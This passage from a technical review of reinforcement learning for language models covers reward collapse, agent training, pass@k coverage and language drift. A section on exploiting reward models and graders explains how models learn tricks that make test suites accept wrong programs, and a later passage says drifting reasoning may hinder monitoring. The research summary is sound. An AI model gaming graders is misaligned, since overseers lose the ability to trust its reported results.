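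The evidence against the length term for wrong answers is therefore weaker than the three collapses suggest. If chance alone had decided which run survived, it would have been one of the two runs with $\beta=0$ in 40% of cases. The formula printed for these runs also subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ from the reward of a wrong answer, which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, whereas the paper's theory assumes that long ones are penalised more. The data fit the printed formula better, since answers at step 600 were longer in runs with larger $\beta$ (1,598, 1,823 and 2,912 tokens on average) and the run with the largest $\beta$ collapsed last. A broader comparison of 11 reward designs gives the paper's advice more support, because designs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently collapsed, while most of the others remained stable.

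The collapsed runs earned less reward than the surviving run, so they did not exploit the reward in the usual sense. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the surviving run's 84.4% accuracy earned it at least 0.844 per test question. The second run with $\beta=0$ could have earned at most $0.596\times1.3\approx0.775$, even if its answers had taken no tokens. Group normalisation had pushed the model to shorten its answers beyond the point where doing so increased the reward. The paper's remedy, ACOER, gives the length bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a running average of recent correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It shortened MATH-500 answers by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the starting level.

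### Exploiting reward models and graders

In true exploitation, the reward goes up while the quality it should measure goes down. Researchers first studied this closely in models trained on human preferences, where a reward model stands in for people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the source of "true" preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a language model trained against an imitation, its true score first rose and then fell. They fitted the change with

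$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. On this curve, a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point has lost the entire gain.

The problem persists wherever a learned model supplies the reward. In 2025, DeepSeek found that its helpfulness reward rose while programming accuracy fell. Attempts to predict which changes to a reward model will be misleading have had only short-term success. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or keeping the model close to its starting point, but they lose some real improvement by doing so.

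Programs that check answers avoid a reward model's errors but can have flaws of their own. For example, a test suite may accept a wrong program. GRPO reinforces a trick that fools the grader just as it would any other rewarded strategy, but the model must first produce the trick by chance. If the model cannot solve a problem, the first successful trick is the only rewarded rollout in its group, so it gets the largest possible advantage. Training on very hard problems can therefore teach a model much more about flaws in the grader than about how to solve the problems.

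This also explains why some models exploit a reward more readily than others. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the trick cannot learn it, and cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted exploiting the reward even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Exploitation also depends on the supply of honest rewards, the length of training and the strength of penalties such as the KL penalty. A run without exploitation may therefore reflect a weak model or a short run as much as a sound grader, and the same reward may fail with a stronger model.

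## Experiments with agents that act over many turns

In most of the runs described so far, a model wrote one answer to one question, but an agent works over several turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a game move, and then receives a reply from the search engine or game program. GRPO usually gives the whole exchange a single reward. If an agent makes four good searches and then misreads the last page, all five actions get the same negative advantage.

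The context also includes the replies, which the model did not write. Training programs usually exclude this text from the update, but the model still has to continue from it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that two Qwen models gave lower probabilities to their responses as they read more rounds of search results. Successful and failed rollouts for a question also tend to start with much the same search, so GRPO rewards an action in one rollout and penalises nearly the same action in another.

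### How training can suppress shared actions

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at a question, each with five actions, and the first four actions are the same in substance. Only the first attempt succeeds, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the shared actions match word for word and every token has equal weight, their updates cancel and their probabilities don't change.

Real attempts seldom match exactly. Suppose the searches in the failed attempt have slightly more unusual wording. Improbable tokens tend to have longer gradients, so let the gradient of each shared action have length 1 in the successful attempt and 1.5 in the failed one, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two. For the final actions, let the lengths be the same and the similarity 0.2. If different actions don't affect each other, the log-probabilities of the successful attempt change as follows, in units of the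 step size.

| Part of the successful attempt | Push from its own reward | Push from the failed attempt | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four shared actions | +1.00 | −1.35 | −0.35 |
| Final action | +1.00 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Whole attempt | +5.00 | −5.70 | −0.70 |

The update makes the right final action more likely but the successful attempt as a whole less likely. Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. They prove that it gets worse when failed responses are improbable and when the model represents them similarly to correct ones. In one pair of attempts from their data, the model searched for the winner of Australian rugby league's 2015 grand final and found almost the same passages both times. It earned the reward when it answered "North Queensland Cowboys" but not when it answered "North Queensland".

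Their experiments used Search-R1, a published recipe for training models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At first, the probability of correct responses barely changed while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising, and then it fell sharply as the gradients exploded. The team also tested single updates on a small set of questions, each starting from the same weights. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update lowered the probability of the correct responses for more than half of the questions. By then, in about 60% of failed rollouts, the first search found the same documents as a correct rollout.

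The remedy penalizes updates that make an action less likely in a rollout whose advantage is zero or positive. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. All four Qwen models tested collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO but remained stable with the penalty.

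This is good evidence that falling probabilities are a necessary step in these collapses, but weaker evidence that shared actions cause the fall, because the penalty would also counteract drops caused by noisy updates or numerical mismatch. Deng and colleagues doubt the mismatch explanation because PPO is usually more stable on the same tasks. That suggests mismatch alone is not enough to cause a collapse, but it could still contribute, since PPO also calculates advantages differently.

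### When penalties outweigh rewards

In the search-agent training that Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the model's outputs turned into garbled characters and then into endless repetition. They blame an imbalance between positive and negative advantages, with negative ones dominating almost throughout training. They argue that without enough rewarded text to anchor it, the model drifts away from coherent language.

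GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the rollouts in a group, so an imbalance between the positive and negative totals must come from clipping or from differences in rollout length. If the failed rollouts are twice as long as the successful ones and every token has equal weight, the negative total is twice as large as the positive one.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R³L*, add that penalising a wrong token spreads its probability over the vocabulary rather than directing it towards useful tokens, which raises entropy. Their method leaves the shared beginning of paired attempts out of the update and triples positive advantages. It also has the model diagnose failed attempts and retry them, so the reported relative gains of 5% to 52% reflect the whole method and can't be credited to any one change.

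Wu and colleagues estimated how often GRPO penalises useful steps. They counted a penalised search as probably correct if every document it found also appeared in a successful rollout for the same question. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 44% of penalised searches met this test. The net harm is probably smaller, because the successful rollouts raise the probability of similar searches.

Their remedy, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty on a search according to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also found. At the final answer, it scales up the positive advantages to match the negative ones. The team compared it with GRPO and Deng's penalty. Scores measure word overlap with the true answer, averaged over seven question-answering tests.

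| Model | GRPO | Deng's penalty | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2, collapsed at step 58 of 205 | 54.7, no collapse | 56.7, no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.6, collapsed at step 292 of 410 | No usable checkpoint | 52.3, no collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.8, collapsed at step 40 of 205 | 49.5, no collapse | 51.3, no collapse |

In another team's tests, Deng's remedy therefore worked on two models and failed on a third. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because both methods protect useful early steps from penalties. The results for CalibAdv come only from its developers.

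### Reasoning that ignores the question

In 2025 the RAGEN project, which trained agents on small games and other tasks, reported that their reasoning became repetitive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a version of this problem that entropy cannot detect. The agent's reasoning varies, but it draws on the same stock of variations whatever the task. They call this *template collapse*. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning,

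$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The total variety $H(Z)$ is the sum of the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, and $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety that remains for a given prompt. Suppose an agent faces four equally common puzzles and knows four plans. If it uses a different plan for each puzzle, $I(X;Z)$ is 1.39 and $H(Z\mid X)$ is zero. If it picks a plan at random every time, $I(X;Z)$ is zero and $H(Z\mid X)$ is 1.39. $H(Z)$ is the same in both cases, but the usual entropy measure, $H(Z\mid X)$, is higher for the agent that ignores the puzzle, which makes that agent look healthier.

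To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the prompt during training, the team checks which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts, guessing would find the right one 1.6% of the time. In their runs, the share of correct matches dropped before the success rate did. Across runs, the best estimate of dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

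Their explanation is that when a prompt's rollouts all earn similar rewards, the reward gradient shrinks but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stay the same size. These two terms don't depend on the task, so they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different prompts. To test this, the team sorted prompts from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by how much each prompt's rewards varied, then trained one model on each quarter of the prompts.

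| Prompts used | Success rate | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Most varied rewards | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Least varied rewards | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The model clearly learns more from prompts with varied rewards, but the covariance rule predicts this without referring to templates. Two other results fit the explanation less well. If the KL and entropy terms erase the differences, adjusting their strength should change the dependence, but it mostly changed entropy. And when the team kept every prompt but used only the eight best and eight worst rollouts for each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Selecting the prompts with the most varied rewards raised success to 23.6% and dependence to 1.80.

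### Comparing algorithms under the same conditions

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training methods from a common starting point. They first stabilised GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Imitating the model's own best attempts before training added 20.7 percentage points to the success rate, a penalty for malformed actions 7.3, and a KL penalty 18.1. These steps matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. The next table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

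| Method | Difference from GRPO | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 62.4% | 57.7% |
| GSPO | Clips whole responses | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| CISPO | Keeps the gradients of clipped tokens | 54.4% | 54.7% |
| SAPO | Fades out extreme ratios gradually | 25.2% | 52.1% |
| GiGPO | Also compares actions taken in the same situation | 81.1% | 56.6% |
| GRPO with filtering | Drops groups that all succeed or all fail | 49.6% | 46.2% |
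| GiGPO with filtering | Both changes | 60.6% | 76.8% |

CISPO and SAPO improved quickly on ALFWorld and collapsed around step 130. Unlike ordinary clipping, both methods keep lowering a token's probability after a failed rollout, even when that probability has already fallen a long way. Excluding failed responses that had already become much less likely raised success to 78.9% with CISPO and 76.9% with SAPO, compared with 38.5% and 48.1% with a stronger KL penalty. These results, from a different team and on different tasks, support the view that repeated penalties drive collapse, but they do not test whether shared actions are the reason.

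GSPO was stable in ARLArena, but in Deng's search experiments it also collapsed until the team added the penalty. ARLArena's careful preparation or the difference in tasks may explain why the results differed.

The filtering results also complicate RAGEN-2's account. RAGEN-2 treats this filter, which gave DAPO its largest gain in mathematics, as a mild form of its own prompt selection, but in ARLArena the filter made GRPO worse on both tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that groups in which every attempt fails still teach the agent to format its actions, because malformed actions receive an extra penalty, and that the filter removes this training signal. More policy lag also reduced success.

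### Missing documents and rewards for single steps

The environment can matter as much as the algorithm. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search-agent studies use lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. In 866 cases it was right in some rollouts and wrong in others, so the updates rewarded lucky guesses as if they were good searches.

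Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points and moved Search-R1 from third place to first among four methods. When the team instead removed the unanswerable questions, results with the two versions of Wikipedia were within about one point of each other, so the missing documents caused the difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the documents matter more than the algorithm. That is too strong as a general rule, since the four methods differed by almost 5 points in the main setting and by almost 16 on one base model.

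Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer, had the best average in three of five settings. The other three methods give credit to individual steps, which should help if the main problem is a single reward for many decisions. One of them, IGPO, rewards each search for making the true answer more probable. It scored 49.1% with a Qwen3 model, close to Search-R1's 49.5%, but only 29.7% with the base model, where Search-R1 reached 45.5%.

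Repeating the training data made runs less stable. With the number of updates fixed at about 700, at least one method collapsed when training repeated a set of 9,000 or 15,000 questions. Search-R1 and GiGPO trained smoothly on 45,000 questions seen once. The best checkpoints were about equally good for all three dataset sizes, so a developer who saves and tests checkpoints may lose little to a late collapse.

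### Which skills produce the gain

A higher score doesn't show whether an agent learned to search better. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and writing the answer. Each role is assigned to either the trained or the untrained version of a model, and the two versions produce each rollout together, with live searches. Testing all 16 assignments shows what each trained role contributes.

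The gain from using the trained model in one role can depend on whether it also fills the others. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, using a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model only for reasoning raised the score by 0.1 points and using it only for decisions lowered the score by 2.5, but using it for both raised the score by 6.4. The researchers therefore used Shapley values, which average a role's contribution over every order in which the trained model could take over the roles.

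| Model | Accuracy before and after | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.8% → 45.2% | 70% | 7% | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.5% → 48.2% | 40% | 9% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% → 44.2% | 33% | 18% | 15% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1% → 17.2% | 27% | 26% | 0% | 47% |

Gains reached almost 32 points, but better queries explain little of them. Chandradevan and colleagues attribute at most 15% of the gains to better queries, although three entries in their tables show 16%. In two Qwen models, giving the untrained model the passages that the trained agent had found added at most 3 points, while trained reasoning added 11 to 22. Zhao's team found something similar by comparing queries made from the same point in a search. After training with three of the four methods, including Search-R1, agents' queries found fewer of the relevant documents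 than the untrained model's queries did.

Some of the other gains also reflect narrower improvements than they appear to. Under more lenient grading, the answer role's share for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38% to −5%, so most of that gain came from putting answers in the required form. The decision role mainly learned to search a fixed number of times. In the two Qwen models tested, a rule that set the number of searches in advance, such as one for Natural Questions, came within one point of the trained agent's accuracy. The smallest Llama model stopped searching and still gained 15 points, while its share of properly formatted answers rose from 40% to 100%.

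## Before-and-after comparisons: new abilities or better use of old ones

An agent can score higher by learning to format its answers, without learning anything new about the task, and there are similar doubts about gains in mathematics and programming. A model whose accuracy rises from 10% to 40% may have learned new methods, or it may now reliably use a method that it previously found only occasionally. To distinguish these cases, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. When k is large, this share is called the model's *coverage*. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, training did not have to create the solution.

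### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) started the dispute. It compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

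They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through one GRPO run on competition problems.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

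On the test problems, the first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. Lower entropy explains only part of such losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature to match the starting model's entropy, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the starting model's. A model that had instead learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts.

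### Longer training and the ProRL models

In May 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite result for ProRL, a recipe for much longer training. They suspected that earlier runs had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the model had time to explore. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It uses GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, a filter that removes uninformative prompts, and a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically reset.

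Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the released ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. Out of about 3,400 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a leg-counting task, the first version solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the first version solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, including a planning task called BoxNet, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore widened coverage on some tasks but lost more than it gained overall.

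Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question on average once in 1,000 attempts, then 47% of the time only one of two sets of 1,000 attempts will include a correct answer. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain the gap between 175 and 48.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by proposing that training narrows coverage at first and widens it later. In Yue's 450-step run, coverage instead fell faster as training went on, although ProRL's runs were longer.

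### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Most of the training problems resemble A, so the model learns to use the method that works on A more often and the one that works on B less often. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
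|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

At large k, both models are almost certain to solve A, so the comparison depends on B. Coverage can also rise for the same reason. If the success rate on B had risen from 0.01% to 1%, its pass@256 would have risen from 2.5% to 92%, but average accuracy would have barely changed.

For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k changes with $p$ at the rate

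$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k=256$, this rate is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1%, but about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one in eight. Yuan and colleagues infer that once a problem has produced one correct rollout in a group of eight, more training on it cannot expand coverage. That is slightly too strong, because a problem with a success rate of 0.5% produces a correct rollout in about 4% of such groups, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

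In their training run, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting level. Those updates could only make wrong answers less likely, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every rollout is wrong.

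### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that lucky guesses inflate the starting models' scores. Their alternative, *CoT-pass@k*, uses the same formula but counts an answer only if the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) is also correct. If 10 of 1,024 responses have the right answer and only one of those has correct reasoning, pass@100 is about 64% and CoT-pass@100 is about 10%.

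Wen and colleagues applied this measure to the published DAPO model and its 32-billion-parameter starting model. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was much smaller on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva. The covariance rule predicts such an effect if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

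Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a grader biased toward long, explicit solutions would also favour the trained model.

Yue's team had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. Among these grade-school word problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the starting model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses matter on AIME at very large k, but they do not explain the whole pattern.

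### What repeated failure can prove

A model that fails all $K$ independent attempts at a problem may still have a success rate as high as $1-0.05^{1/K}$, at 95% confidence. Cai and colleagues calculate that this is about 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.29% for 1,024. A problem can therefore move from "unsolved" to "solved" when training makes an existing solution a few times more likely.

Sampling settings also matter. Yue's team used a top-p limit of 0.95, which restricts the sampler at each position to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. This can make a correct solution impossible to sample even though the model gives it some probability. Wu and colleagues point out that without such a limit, a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Repeated failures then can't prove that the model is unable to produce a solution, so "new ability"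 has to mean that a solution has gone from practically never appearing to appearing sometimes.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that reads images solved none of a set of harder mazes in up to 512 attempts each. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. These results show only that valid solutions were extremely rare before training, although the paper concludes that the starting model had none. The constructed tasks described earlier give better evidence of new skills.

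### Coverage and solution routes in one set of models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both gains and losses of coverage in the same models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, using 200 steps of GRPO. They added 5,000 programming problems in a second Qwen run.

The most common result, especially in mathematics, was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. On BoxNet, however, the Qwen model trained on mathematics improved from 3.8% to 9.9% at pass@1 and from 34% to 51% at pass@1024. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. On AIME 2025, the same mathematics training raised coverage for one model and lowered it for the other. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of Qwen's change on CodeContests, a set of programming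 problems. A change in pass@1 is therefore not enough to tell whether coverage rose or fell, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training, and another 16 after. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped the descriptions into routes, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). One programming question asked for the smallest difference between array elements at least a given distance apart. The starting model used three routes, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 responses.

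In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a route that did not appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On a question about finding patterns that occur close together, the starting model compared every pair of occurrences in all 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16. This is weaker evidence for new strategies than it seems, because a route that the starting model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time. A second batch of responses from the starting model would therefore also contain some routes missing from the first.

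### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model that first picks a strategy $z$ for problem $x$ and then uses it to produce an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The model has a fixed list of strategies. Each training problem supports every strategy that solves it, and this support carries over to a new problem in proportion to how similar the model's representations of the two problems are. After long training with a very weak KL penalty, only the strategies with the most total support survive. If $S$ is the set of survivors, $M$ is the set of strategies that solve the new problem, and $\pi_0$ gives their probabilities before training, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

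$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose a new problem has a similarity of 0.5 to one training problem and 0.3 to another. Algebra solves both training problems, so its support is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Exhaustive search solves only the more similar one, so its support is 0.5. Search disappears, and if the new problem needs it, the model can no longer solve that problem, however often it used search before.

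Now suppose geometry also solves both training problems, and the model originally chose algebra three times as often as geometry. Training keeps both strategies, and the weak KL penalty preserves their ratio, so the model picks geometry 25% of the time. Without the penalty, the more common strategy takes over, as in the earlier example with three strategies.

The theory gives sufficient conditions for coverage to fall or rise at $N$ attempts, assuming that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly. At $N=1{,}024$, coverage falls by more than 10 percentage points if the starting model's success rate was above 0.29% on at least 95% of the questions and training leaves the model with no working strategy on at least 20% of them. Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the starting model's success rate was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of the questions and the trained model's is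 above 0.29% on at least 95% of them.

If the share of questions is $\alpha$ instead of 20%, the 0.29% becomes $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$, the 0.024% becomes $1/(4N)$, and the 95% becomes $1-\alpha/4$. The guaranteed loss is then $\alpha/2$ and the guaranteed gain is $\alpha/4$.

Qwen's result on BoxNet does not meet the condition for a gain. For any $\alpha$, the trained model would have to solve more than 56% of the questions within $N$ attempts, and Qwen solved 51%. The theorem shows that coverage can grow when training makes rare strategies more common, but not that this happened on BoxNet. It also cannot show whether training creates new strategies, because the list of strategies is fixed from the start.

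### Losses on tasks outside the training set

The same mechanism predicts that training on one subject can worsen performance on another. In Cheng's experiments, reinforcement learning always improved mathematics, but its effects on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks were mixed. After training on the same problems, Qwen's and Gemma's performance moved in opposite directions on many of these tasks. Adding programming problems helped Qwen's programming without improving everything else.

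The researchers also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. Gemma then got worse on every task outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on many tasks but improved on some. In the theory, fine-tuning should cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning because it supports only the strategy in the worked solution, while reinforcement learning supports every strategy that works on a training problem. The solutions came from another Qwen model, which may explain why Gemma's performance fell more.

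Fine-tuning does not always narrow coverage, though. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a single mathematics dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with DAPO. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, it solved 55%, compared with 67%. The quality of the demonstrations and their fit with the model probably matter as much as the training method.

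### Agents and curriculum training

An agent's coverage depends on how many attempts it gets and how long each attempt can be. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to search for the director's name and then for the person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts will not help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each can use up to $T$ rounds of search.

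Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on expert searches. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind the model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds each.

| Kind of question | Starting model | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
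| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the agent gained five questions and lost one after GRPO. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with fine-tuning is stronger, as the GRPO-trained agent solved nine of these questions that the fine-tuned model did not, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO-trained agent did not. Based on their analysis of the mechanism, they attribute the gain to better use of the passages the agent finds and to a shift among strategies it already had, which fits Cheng's account of coverage growing without new strategies.

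Curriculum training produced larger gains in coverage. Across the five models that Cai and colleagues tested, the starting models failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Ordinary training raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points, slightly more than the curriculum did, but it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18 points. The paper's pass@1 figures are less reliable than its pass@256 figures. Its main table gives one curriculum-trained model a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH-500, but a more detailed table lists 63.9% as the model's pass@2 and 46.1% as its pass@1. The stronger model's solutions in the curriculum may also account for some of the new coverage.

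### Drifting language

A reward for the final answer does not require the reasoning to stay readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this mixing improved readability but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller (2026) suggest in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that odd wording develops when a model has to discover new behaviour, and not when training only draws out behaviour that the starting model already had.

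One paper defines language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output. It proves that fine-tuning on examples limits this drift, while reinforcement learning on final answers does not. It also proves that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infers that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get better performance.

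The proof does not show such a trade-off for wording, because the divergence depends on answers as well as reasoning. Suppose human solutions to a problem are right 60% of the time. A model that reasons in the same words but gives the right answer 99.9% of the time has a divergence of about 2.1, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a divergence of about 4.9. The divergence grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even if its wording never changes. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same words lead to different answers, their meaning has drifted.

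They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school word problems, with five seeds for reinforcement learning and five for fine-tuning. They measured readability by showing three other models part of the reasoning without the question and checking how often those models could predict the answer. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

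Qwen also had the least to learn. Before training, it often solved the problem and then kept writing new questions and answers, so the grader, which read the last answer, marked it wrong. Learning to stop could account for about two-thirds of its gain. Llama and Gemma started with much lower accuracy. Llama's rose from about 8% to 23%, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign of new behaviour. But a model that solves 8% of problems in one attempt may solve far more in many attempts, so the test does not show that Llama lacked the skill before training. With only one dataset and three models, the difference between Qwen and the other two could also reflect how weak Llama and Gemma were at the task.

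Sullivan and Koller also had models with different seeds read each other's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned ones were, which suggests that the runs diverged. If larger models behave the same way, one model may not be able to follow another's reasoning well enough to monitor it, even if both were trained on the same problems.

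## Measurements inside the model: weights, features and decisive tokens

The most direct way to check what training changed inside a model is to compare its weights before and after. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared them for ten language models and seven training algorithms, and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Fine-tuning on written answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

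The changed weights lay in almost every layer. To test whether changing these weights alone produces the gain, the researchers repeated two runs while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The partly frozen models did slightly better than those from the full runs, in one case scoring 72.2% on MATH-500 instead of 69.8%. Their weights also ended within 0.0001 of those from the full runs. This match is weak evidence, because a few hundred small updates probably move few weights further than that, so the starting model's weights might be just as close.

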